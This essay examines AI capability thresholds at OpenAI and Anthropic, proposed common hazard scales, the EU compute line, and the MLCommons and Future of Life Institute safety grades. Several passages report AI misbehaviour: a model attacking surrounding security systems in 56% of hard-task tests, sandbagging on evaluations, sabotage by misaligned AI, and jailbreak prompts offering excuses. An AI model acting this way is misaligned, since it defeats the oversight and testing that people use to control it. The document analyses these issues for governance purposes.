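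Companies will also be tempted to advertise whichever half looks better, just as a software company could promote an EAL4 certificate without mentioning its assumptions. Describing the depth in words, such as "limited" or "moderate", should make it harder to mistake for a safety grade than a number would. Readers could set their own requirements for each half. An insurer might demand moderate assurance and no unfixed serious faults, which only B meets. A customer with a low-stakes use for the chatbot might reasonably accept either company.

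## Capability thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic, and a proposed common scale

An auditor who tests a model for dangerous abilities usually has to judge the results against a capability threshold that the developer wrote, and for now the developer also decides when its model has crossed it. OpenAI and Anthropic have the best-known sets of thresholds. OpenAI dropped its two lowest levels because it wasn't using them, and Anthropic gave up its plans for the highest levels because it couldn't work out in advance what they should require.

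### OpenAI's cut from four levels to two

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. OpenAI could not release a model while its risk remained High, or go on training one while its risk remained Critical. In April 2025 the company removed Low and Medium. According to the change log in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), those levels "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work".

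If a scale needs one cutoff for each decision that depends on it, this was a sensible cut from OpenAI's point of view. It could release Low and Medium models alike, so the line between them didn't affect what it did. The two levels that remain still make three tiers, because a model can fall short of High. OpenAI now applies them to three kinds of ability:

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
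| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does the whole job without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
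| Self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Does research better than any human scientist, or produces a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI must keep a model rated High under tight security during development. If the rating is for biology or cybersecurity, the model also needs safeguards against misuse before release. Before using a model rated High in cybersecurity widely inside the company, OpenAI must also have safeguards against the model doing harm on its own. In April 2025, OpenAI hadn't specified the safeguards that a Critical model needs during development, and its rule was to halt further development until it had.

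Three of the definitions include a baseline year. OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, and both levels of self-improvement against its own research in 2024. The fixed years keep the thresholds from rising as people get used to better tools, whereas a hospital's safety quartile has no fixed baseline.

People outside OpenAI had more use for the lower levels. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz (2025) concedes that by 2025 every decent model would be at least Medium, and that everyone had agreed Medium models could be released. But he had used the four levels as a scale for comparing models, with Low at 1 and Critical at 4. He put GPT-4 Turbo, a November 2023 model, at about 2.1 for cybersecurity and 1.5 for persuasion.

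Mowshowitz's argument about early warning concerns persuasion, which OpenAI removed from the framework at the same time. He thinks a company should be "tracking and evaluating risks long before they become problems". OpenAI's recent models had already reached Medium for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Axios that the framework was meant for catastrophic risks and was "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI".

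The same argument applies to the levels OpenAI dropped. Suppose models take a year to pass through each of the four old tiers. People who hear that the latest model is Medium know that High is at most a year away, but if they hear only that it isn't High, it could be up to two years away. Experts can make a better estimate from the test results OpenAI still publishes with its major releases, but most people can't. Google DeepMind (2025) also narrowed its main thresholds to the most critical threats, but in April 2026 it added a new kind, Tracked Capability Levels, in some areas.

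### From High to Critical in six months

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026 and strengthened its safeguards with each later launch. By the summer, the High models included GPT-5.6 Sol. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical for Astra, and on September 1 it concluded that the model, later released as GPT-6 Astra, had met the Critical threshold, making it the first to receive that rating. High had been the top cybersecurity rating in use for only about six months. In 2025, Mowshowitz had already worried about how quickly models would get from one level to the next.

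In response to the August finding, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of it as an agent, including in training. OpenAI had also paused some frontier training for two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, and held back some larger training runs for longer, so the effect of the rating is hard to separate from that of the incident.

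Despite its Critical rating, Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own tests. On a set of tests designed to trick the models into giving harmful cybersecurity help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of cases and Astra in none. This second test ran without the safeguards that protect customers. If the results are representative, the more dangerous model was also the better behaved one, which a reader who took "Critical" for a safety grade would not expect.

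In December, the UK AI Security Institute published independent test results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). It reported that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because there were no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Even so, the improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol is large, and the institute considers the result support for the Critical rating.

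The change also suggests how much the High tier had left out. On a long task, steady progress can look like a sudden jump. Suppose a task has 30 steps and a model must get all of them right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will finish about once in 800 attempts, while one that gets each step right 99.5% of the time will finish 86% of the time. The first model can already do most of the work, but a pass-or-fail test will score it near zero. OpenAI's levels also didn't show progress, because every model from February's to GPT-5.6 Sol had the same rating. A record of how far each model got would have given more warning than the levels or a pass-or-fail test.

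The problem recurs at Critical, where GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have the same rating and there is no higher one for later models. Models have also reached the maximum score on some tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of exploiting known flaws, and OpenAI had to build a new version from 20 more recent flaws, partly because it feared that the old ones had leaked into the training data.

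Resetting the cutoffs, as the EU did when its top grade filled up, would be a mistake here. A refrigerator that drops from A+++ to C loses only prestige, but if OpenAI reset its cutoffs so that Astra dropped from Critical to High, Astra would need fewer safeguards while being just as dangerous. Adding levels above the top worked badly for refrigerators but makes more sense for dangerous abilities, provided developers must meet a new requirement at each added level.

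The cybersecurity threshold may also move by itself. OpenAI defines it by what a model can do to hardened real-world systems, so as defenders repair more flaws, a model that met the definition in 2026 might not meet it later. A lower rating would then be justified, because the danger would have fallen. The framework also lets OpenAI relax the safeguards a level requires, without changing the model's rating, if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, keep its own protections stronger than the other developer's, and judge that overall risk would not meaningfully increase.

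### Anthropic's unfinished upper levels

Anthropic, by contrast, began with levels that described safeguards in detail. Under the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, a model with certain dangerous abilities needed the safeguards of a matching AI Safety Level, or ASL. Anthropic (2026) explains that it defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in considerable detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them later, because it couldn't tell what safeguards models several generations away would need.

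The lower levels did some good. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025, and says the policy pushed it to develop better classifiers, which are programs that block content related to chemical and biological weapons. But the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that the company was abandoning parts of the system of levels well before replacing it. In October 2024, "ASL" stopped referring to models and came to mean only a set of safeguards. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it had models at the level below, explaining that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

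A serious objection to any single scale for AI is that a model might be close to helping with weapons and nowhere near automating research. If one level covers both abilities, the developer must either apply safeguards that some of the risks don't yet call for or wait until all of them do. Buyers of security products had the same trouble with assurance levels, and manufacturers eventually added plus signs to most certificates.

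Levels can also change just as a company reaches them. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of people getting past the safeguards. These may well be good reasons, but when a company writes the standard it has to meet, outsiders can't easily tell whether it changed the standard to fix a mistake or to make it easier to meet. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) criticized Anthropic for not explaining how it set its thresholds. On weapons, it quoted the company as being "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold".

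The February 2026 rewrite dropped the upper levels. Anthropic found that listing controls for future models was too rigid, and now describes the kind of argument a developer should be able to make about the risk. It also dropped the levels because researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, had concluded that no company could currently protect a model against top-priority operations by the most capable foreign intelligence services. Anthropic admits that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

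The version that took effect on July 8, 2026 has four thresholds, each with a single cutoff:

| Threshold | What the AI could do | What Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do |
|---|---|---|
| Known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Significantly help people with basic technical training | Keep its ASL-3 protections or improve on them |
| New kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Replace the rare experts that a well-funded team would otherwise need | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response |
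| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Publish its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the remaining risk |
| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress | Attempt ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, and publish reports with outside review |

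For each threshold, Anthropic also makes recommendations for the whole industry, which are usually more demanding. At the last threshold, for example, it recommends that developers be able to argue that even a hostile government couldn't steal the model and that their own chief executive couldn't misuse it. Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting these recommendations alone.

The automated-research threshold shows how hard it is to define even one cutoff. "Dramatically" means at least doubling the rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, so effective computing power rises ninefold. Doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one, an 81-fold rise (9 × 9). But AI might only double a rate that would otherwise have fallen by half, leaving progress at its normal pace. In July Anthropic decided that this wouldn't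 count as crossing the threshold, because there might be no further acceleration. It had already revised the definition in April, and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It also suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder requirements might be sensible, which would bring back something like OpenAI's Medium.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund's assessment of the February rewrite. Their first reaction was rather negative, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its implied promise to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. They thought this made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and other companies more likely to weaken their own promises. They became more positive after studying the details. The old promise had an escape clause, and they had doubted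 that Anthropic would pause, so they preferred an honest statement of what it would do. They also valued the new Risk Reports, which cover some models that only Anthropic's staff can use.

Williams and Freund's main remaining concern was that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. The policy requires outside review only if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and redactions have removed important information from the public report. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has also been able to demand a review. This is an improvement, but it still relies on a body within Anthropic's own structure to request the review.

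### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic had expected its thresholds to show clearly when a dangerous capability had arrived, so that it could tell governments and rivals. Instead it found what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests were too easy for a pass to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

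Quick tests of this kind are good at ruling danger out and poor at confirming it, and some made-up numbers show why that stops being useful. Say there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed the threshold. Any model that has will pass the quick test. Among models that haven't, only 10% pass at first, so a fail is common and settles the matter. As models improve, 90% of those still short of the threshold pass as well. The probability that a model with a pass has crossed the threshold is then

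0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 32%.

The test has moved the estimate by two points. Adding a laboratory trial that gives the right answer 80% of the time would raise the probability to 66% if the trial suggests danger, or lower it to 11% if it suggests safety. Neither result would convince a sceptic. If the trial takes nine months and new models arrive every three months, the tested model will be three generations old by the time the trial ends.

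Repeating a test can reduce ordinary measurement error, but it doesn't solve this problem, because more runs of an easy test only confirm that the model can pass an easy test.

A company doesn't need certainty to act. At a probability of 32%, safeguards are worthwhile if the harm they would prevent is more than about three times their cost. Anthropic applied safeguards when it was unsure, and OpenAI treated "cannot rule out" as sufficient reason to tighten security around Astra. Ambiguity is a bigger problem when persuading others. A rival or legislator who would have to bear large costs can look at the same evidence and reasonably say that nobody has proved anything.

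A certifier could make this easier by awarding three results instead of two: ruled out, not ruled out, and confirmed. The middle result would accurately describe models whose tests were inconclusive, and a regulator could attach precautions to it. But most models could keep that result indefinitely if nobody has to pay for better tests.

### When a low rating pays

Unlike bond issuers and refrigerator makers, who want high grades, a developer that rates its own model's dangerous abilities has reason to want a low one, because a higher level means extra security, delays and possibly a halt. Anthropic gave this as one reason for rewriting its policy. Williams and Freund explain that the old policy attached such burdensome requirements to the upper thresholds that the company had an incentive not to declare it had reached them.

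A developer's interests can differ greatly from everyone else's. Suppose safeguards cost a company $200 million and prevent all the harm from a model that has crossed the threshold. If the company wrongly denies a crossing, it loses $500 million in lawsuits and lost business, while the total harm to society, including the company, is $10 billion. The company gains from declaring a crossing only if the probability of one is above 40% (200/500), but society gains if it is above 2% (200/10,000). At the 32% from the biology example, the company would not declare a crossing. Most of the zone of ambiguity can easily fall between 2% and 40%, in which case a self-interested company would resolve nearly every doubt in its own favour.

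Many of the effects of grade inflation would then be reversed. Models would bunch just below a threshold instead of just above it. A developer that ran two equally noisy tests and reported the lower score would understate its model's ability by as much as a bond issuer overstates quality by publishing the better of two ratings. The developer could also get a low score by putting little effort into testing, since a model may show an ability only with the right tools and prompting. OpenAI acknowledges this by treating any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

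Unlike a refrigerator, an AI model might deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's framework lists this as an area for research and recommends either finding a test that overcomes it or assuming the worst plausible score.

Splitting one expensive threshold into several cheaper ones might make a company more willing to admit each crossing, but only if the penalty for wrongly denying one stays high. In the example, if a first step cost $50 million and the penalty were still $500 million, the company would do better to declare once the probability that it had crossed reached 10%. If the penalty also fell to a quarter, or $125 million, the company would again wait for 40%.

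The record so far is better than this calculation implies. OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical for Astra the day after it reached that conclusion, and Anthropic took precautions that it could have argued were unnecessary. Both have reputations to protect, and a developer may be partly glad for the world to know that it has built something so powerful. However, the public is unlikely to find out when a model crosses a threshold but its developer persuades itself otherwise.

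Internal oversight at both companies offers limited protection. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the tests and recommends a decision, but the company's leadership appoints the group, can decide without it, and has the final say unless the board reverses the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each Risk Report. These people know the models best, but they are also responsible for the launch dates.

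### The case for one hazard scale

Outsiders also have difficulty comparing developers because every company has its own thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with frontier safety policies. Their definitions can differ widely even for the same ability. On automated research, a sustained doubling of the rate of progress can be enough to cross Anthropic's threshold, while the corresponding test for OpenAI's Critical level is a fivefold speed-up. In cybersecurity, OpenAI has declared a model Critical. None of Anthropic's four thresholds is for hacking, so Anthropic can still restrict a model with Astra's abilities but cannot announce that it has reached a particular level.

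Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) argue for a common standard in *Risk Tiers*, drawing on an Oxford meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. They would base tiers on expected harm instead of capability. The same model can pose different risks depending on who can use it, what safeguards surround it and how well prepared its potential victims are. A developer could therefore move a system to a lower tier by adding safeguards, which it can't do with a capability threshold.

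Caputo and colleagues offer "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable" as an example of four tiers, but they don't settle on a number, which they think should depend on how much risk society will tolerate and on the sources of each kind of risk. They suggest combining likelihood and severity, so that an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while raising those chances to 95% and 5% might make both unacceptable. A single cutoff on expected harm can produce all four judgments. If the minor harm counts as 1 unit and the serious one as 50, the expected harms are 0.85 and 0.5 in the acceptable cases and 0.95 and 2.5 in the unacceptable ones, so a cutoff of 0.9 separates them.

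A shared scale would also let governments add up the risk across companies. If each of the twelve companies stays in an "acceptable" tier that permits a 0.1% chance of catastrophe per year, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.999¹², or about 1.2% a year. People who would accept a 0.1% risk might not accept a 1.2% risk, but they can't see the combined figure in twelve separate policies.

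Caputo and colleagues accept that nobody can estimate such probabilities well for some risks, especially loss of control. For these, they would use detailed scenarios or, failing that, capability thresholds. They are more hopeful about estimating cybersecurity risks because small attacks should come before large ones and organisations already report many incidents. They also recognise that different approaches have let companies experiment. Adopting a common scale too early could lock everyone into a poor definition.

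*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US proposal that appeared in November without a named author or sponsor, would have the government define AI hazard levels and the safeguards each requires. The standards agency NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would do this work. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners based inside the companies would then check that the safeguards matched each model's level.

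The proposal doesn't specify how many levels there should be. It is modeled on the Energy Department's nuclear hazard categories and the biosafety levels for laboratories, which are numbered in opposite directions. Biosafety level 4 is for the most dangerous microbes, while nuclear category 1 is for the most dangerous facilities. With "High", "Critical" and ASL-3 already in use, it would help if the agencies chose names that make clear which end of the scale is more dangerous.

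The nuclear comparison is strongest on who decides, because an AI developer under this proposal couldn't choose its own hazard category, just as a plant operator can't. That would remove the temptation in the calculation above, at least if the examiners stayed independent. The comparison is weaker on measurement. Nuclear categories depend largely on how much radioactive material a facility holds, which inspectors can measure, whereas federal examiners would have the same ambiguous biology tests that Anthropic has. The timetable is also tight for a field in which models went from the first High rating in cybersecurity to the first Critical one in about six months.

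Support for taking the decision away from companies has grown. In a September 2026 letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition including Consumer Reports and Common Cause urged the US Senate to have the government set binding standards. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December Congress had three serious proposals for a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before an advanced model's release. Approving or refusing a release needs only one cutoff, but a regulator that also wants to match safeguards to danger needs several. Anthropic argues in its policy that third parties should ultimately decide whether a developer's case for safety is good enough.

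Other countries may produce their own scales. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report from the UK House of Commons, lists the definition of harms and acceptable risks among the gaps in regulation. In China, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has an appendix on principles for grading AI safety risks. If the scales differ, a developer could prefer the country with the most lenient one, a form of ratings shopping. Anthropic recommends that governments harmonise their standards for this reason.

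### Europe's single line

The European Union's AI Act avoids having to judge a model's abilities by measuring the computation used to train it. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the elementary steps of computer arithmetic. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model is an exception.

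Developers can estimate this number before training starts. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters, the values a model learns, by the number of tokens, the word fragments it trains on, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations,

just below the line. With 20 trillion tokens it takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ and is above it. The result leaves hardly any zone of ambiguity, and a model can't sandbag it.

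But computing power is only a rough guide to danger. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, then after two years a developer can match the abilities of a model at the line with a ninth of the computing, or about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations. The Commission would have to keep lowering the line to catch the same abilities. GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra are presumably both far above the line, so it also doesn't separate a model that never got through the UK institute's hardest test from one that always did.

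The EU therefore uses the line to decide which developers have to manage systemic risk, and leaves the finer sorting to a code of practice. Caputo and colleagues note that a draft of the code explicitly called for risk tiers, and a sample policy that METR (2025) based mainly on the code has a section for them. Developers write the tiers themselves, so they still have an incentive to rate a model too low. But the code may have led them to grade more kinds of risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for loss of control, and for harmful manipulation, which is closely related to the persuasion category that OpenAI had dropped from its Preparedness Framework.

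## Published safety grades for AI systems and companies

Developers decide for themselves when a model has crossed a capability threshold, but outside organizations also publish safety grades. MLCommons grades chat systems by how often they give harmful answers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades the companies that build them. MLCommons mostly compares systems with one another, while the institute's reviewers apply absolute standards. This difference helps explain why most systems on MLCommons' list are rated "Good" or better, while no company has scored above a C+.

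### Twelve thousand prompts and a secret jury

AILuminate's official test sends a chat system 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazards. Five hazards are physical, such as violent crime, suicide and weapons of mass destruction, and five are nonphysical, such as hate, defamation and breaches of privacy. The other two, sexual content and unqualified professional advice, do harm only in some settings. Some prompts imitate a user who asks outright for something harmful, and others imitate one who knows a little about safety filters and offers an excuse, such as being an AI safety researcher (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025). No prompt imitates an expert attacker. The system answers each prompt only once, so the test can't detect harm that builds up over a long conversation.

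A group of language models judges the answers. MLCommons trained some of them on sample answers rated by majority vote among three people. It keeps the official prompts secret so that developers can't train their systems on them. It also keeps the judges secret, because a developer could use them to filter its system's answers and earn a perfect score even if the system wasn't perfectly safe. MLCommons designed the judges mainly to catch violations, so they also flag many harmless answers.

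### Five grades that can shrink to two

A system's score is the percentage of its answers that the judges count as violations. MLCommons takes the two safest "accessible" systems, which have fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and uses the worse of their scores as a reference. Cutoffs at 3, 1.5 and 0.5 times the reference separate the four lower grades. Only Excellent has an absolute cutoff, at violations in 0.1% of answers, or 12 out of 12,000.

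Very Good therefore covers the range from 0.1% up to half the reference rate. If the reference rate falls to 0.2%, half of it is 0.1%, and Very Good has no room left. As the reference improves further, the other middle grades disappear too:

| Reference rate | Very Good | Good | Fair | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1% to 1% | 1% to 3% | 3% to 6% | 6% or more |
| 0.4% | 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.2% to 0.6% | 0.6% to 1.2% | 1.2% or more |
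| 0.2% | none | 0.1% to 0.3% | 0.3% to 0.6% | 0.6% or more |
| 0.06% | none | none | 0.1% to 0.18% | 0.18% or more |
| 0.03% | none | none | none | above 0.1% |

In the last row, AILuminate has become a pass/fail test. The table assumes that Excellent takes priority where the definitions overlap. For example, with a reference rate of 0.03%, a system that violates the standard in 0.09% of its answers meets the definitions of both Excellent and Poor.

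MLCommons could avoid this by making every cutoff relative, which would keep systems spread across the grades as they improve, or by making every cutoff absolute, which would let buyers compare this year's Good grade with last year's.

### How good "Good" is

In September 2025, the English results on MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* covered 15 systems, all built on models from 2024. None was rated Excellent, four were Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. The Poor system was OLMo, a nonprofit's model that MLCommons had included as a control because it was older and less tuned for safety. The two Fair systems were Mistral models running without the company's output filter, and both were rated Good with it.

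The grades depended heavily on the choice of reference, which was the second-safest accessible system. Gemma 2 9b, a small open model from Google, earned a Very Good, which means it had at most half as many violations as the reference and must have been the safest accessible system. If MLCommons had used Gemma as the reference, every system's ratio would have at least doubled, and the second-safest system would have earned a Fair or Poor instead of a Good.

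The same thing will happen gradually as small models improve. An unchanged system can drop a grade because a new small model is safer, so the scale adjusts automatically. Ghosh and colleagues welcome this as a way of raising expectations. But a grade means little without its date, so MLCommons requires developers to state the benchmark version and to call results from withdrawn versions obsolete.

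MLCommons has since changed which systems can serve as the reference, at least in a related benchmark that tests whether systems can be tricked into unsafe answers. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) keeps the five grades and still uses the second-best accessible system as the reference, but "accessible" now includes models of up to 31 billion parameters. Adding candidates cannot worsen the second-best score, so on any given test the new limit can lower a system's grade but not raise it.

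The jailbreak benchmark, however, covered only three accessible systems, so its reference is the middle one of three. Jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe answers by an average of about 21 percentage points for those three, compared with 7.6 points across all eight systems tested. A larger system may therefore get a high grade partly because the reference resists jailbreaks so poorly.

A relative grade also can't establish that a system is safe enough. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes Good in one place as "a competitive level of safety" and in another as the "minimum acceptable level". A competitive level may not be acceptable. If the reference violated the standard in 10% of its answers, a system that did so in 14% would be Good, and few buyers would find that acceptable. Because "Good" sounds better than "about as safe as a small open model", the name may also mislead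 buyers, as grade names did in the hiring experiment by Pu and colleagues.

Grades can also differ by language. On the French list, which had three graded systems, Mistral Large with its filter was Very Good and Gemma only Good, the reverse of their English grades. MLCommons also named three systems, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, whose providers had prohibited benchmarking or asked it to omit their results. Naming them seems better than Leapfrog's old practice of filling in the lowest score for missing results, because readers can decide for themselves what a missing grade means. But developers can also avoid a bad grade without being named, by first taking a private practice test with the official test's judges and about half as many prompts, then deciding whether to apply for the official one.

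### False alarms and the empty top grade

Ghosh and colleagues think the judges' mistakes are the largest source of error, and warn that the error band around a score can span several grades. If the judges wrongly marked one harmless answer in 100 as a violation, a perfectly safe system would have about 120 violations, ten times as many as the Excellent grade allows. The judges' mistakes may therefore be part of the reason no system has earned the top grade.

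Ghosh and colleagues argue that the other grades are more reliable because the reference system suffers from the same false alarms. That is true, but the false alarms also push grades towards the middle. Suppose a system's true violation rate is 0.4% and the reference's is 1.2%. The system has a third as many violations, so it should be Very Good. False alarms raise the measured rates to about 1.4% and 2.2%, a ratio of 0.64, so it is graded only Good. A system with a true rate of 4% should be Poor, but false alarms lower its ratio from 3.3 to about 2.3, so it is graded Fair.

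MLCommons also grades each hazard separately, and those grades are much less certain. A system can have one violation in a hazard's 1,000 prompts and still be graded Excellent, but not two. Chance also affects the other grades. Suppose the reference has a violation rate of 1%, another system has half that, and their errors are independent. The measured ratio of their rates has a standard error of about 0.08 on the full test and about 0.27 on a single hazard, where a true ratio of 0.5 could easily come out as 0.3 or 0.7.

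Even with perfect judges, a high grade would be weak evidence of safety, because a system could earn a grade of Excellent by refusing to answer anything. MLCommons therefore says the test has only "negative predictive power", meaning it can expose serious weaknesses but can't show that a system has none.

### How seven reviewers grade nine companies

The summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains:

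- Risk assessment (6 indicators), such as tests for dangerous abilities and access for outside testers
- Current harms (9), such as results on safety benchmarks and military use of the company's AI
- Safety frameworks (4), covering how the company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk
- Existential safety (4), such as plans for controlling AI that exceeds human abilities
- Governance and accountability (4), such as protection for whistleblowers
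- Information sharing (10), such as publishing the instructions given to models and reporting incidents

The institute's staff collect public evidence and send each company a survey. Seven outside experts, who volunteer their time, then give letter grades for the domains they know best, using absolute standards. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages the reviewers' grades for each domain and then averages the six domain grades, so each domain counts for a sixth of the total, however many indicators it has. If reviewers weighted the indicators within each domain equally, an indicator on existential safety would count two and a half times as much as one on information sharing.

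The table shows the overall grade in each edition, with the score where available. The 2024 grades come from the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, which quotes the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. The summer 2025 grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
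| Anthropic | C | C+ (2.64) | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C (2.10) | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C− (1.76) | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F | D (1.06) | D | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D+ or lower | F (0.62) | D | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | not graded | D− | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D (1.23) | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | not graded | F (0.37) | D | F (0.47) |
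| Mistral | not graded | not graded | not graded | F (0.33) |

### A C+ that was nearly a B−

On the institute's scale, a C+ is worth 2.3 points and a B− is worth 2.7. Anthropic got a C+ with 2.66 points, which is much closer to a B−, so the institute evidently rounds down. Rounding to the nearest letter would raise six of the nine companies by one step. Anthropic would have a B−, OpenAI a C+, Z.ai and Alibaba a D, and xAI and DeepSeek a D−. Only Mistral would have an F.

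Rounding down is legitimate and applies equally to every company, but the headlines depend on it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic came first but received "only a C+". A grade one step higher in any one domain would have raised Anthropic's score by at least 0.05, enough for a B−.

Changes between editions can be just as slight. OpenAI fell from a C+ in winter 2025 to a C with a score of 2.28, so its score may have dropped by as little as 0.02. The institute also added a reviewer and two indicators, on major safety incidents and military use, between the two editions. A drop that small would not show whether OpenAI had become less careful.

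### Whether the plus and minus signs mean anything

Readers can't check how much the reviewers disagree, because the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. They can still work out how closely the reviewers would have to agree for the plus and minus signs to be reliable.

Suppose four reviewers grade each domain, and their grades for a company have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, or half a letter grade. The company's average grade then has a standard error of 0.5/√4 = 0.25 points in each domain and 0.25/√6, or about 0.10 points, across six domains. By the test theory rule, a difference between two companies is reliable if it exceeds 2.77 standard errors. That threshold is 0.28 points for the overall grade, slightly less than one plus-or-minus step (such as B to B+), which is worth 0.3 or 0.4 points. For a single domain, the threshold is 0.69 points, or about two steps.

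| Reviewers' standard deviation | Reliable difference, overall | Reliable difference, one domain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (half a letter) | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| 1.0 (one letter) | 0.57 | 1.39 |

If reviewers usually agree to within half a letter, the plus and minus signs are therefore just about defensible on the overall grades but not on the domain grades. If reviewers typically differ by a whole letter, even Anthropic's overall lead of 0.38 over OpenAI is uncertain.

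These figures assume that a reviewer's errors in different domains are unrelated. A reviewer who is too hard on one company in every domain would make the overall grades less reliable, but one who is equally hard on every company wouldn't affect how the companies compare. The institute could largely resolve how reliable the grades are by publishing the range of reviewers' grades in each domain, without naming the reviewers.

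### What the missing As tell a reader

No company has earned a B or an A overall in any edition. In summer 2026 the 54 domain grades included no As, six grades in the B range (four of them Anthropic's) and 18 Fs. Because the standards are absolute, the lack of high overall grades shows that the reviewers consider even the best company's practices inadequate, which AILuminate's relative grades can't show.

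A company learns less from these grades about what it would have to do to improve. Reviewers choose their own weights, so nobody can calculate in advance how much an improvement will add to a score. The institute publishes recommendations for each company and describes them on its web page as ways to raise future scores "with relatively modest effort". Some seem to require much more than that. For example, the institute wants OpenAI's leadership to give up its power to overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group, and Anthropic to restore its commitment to pause.

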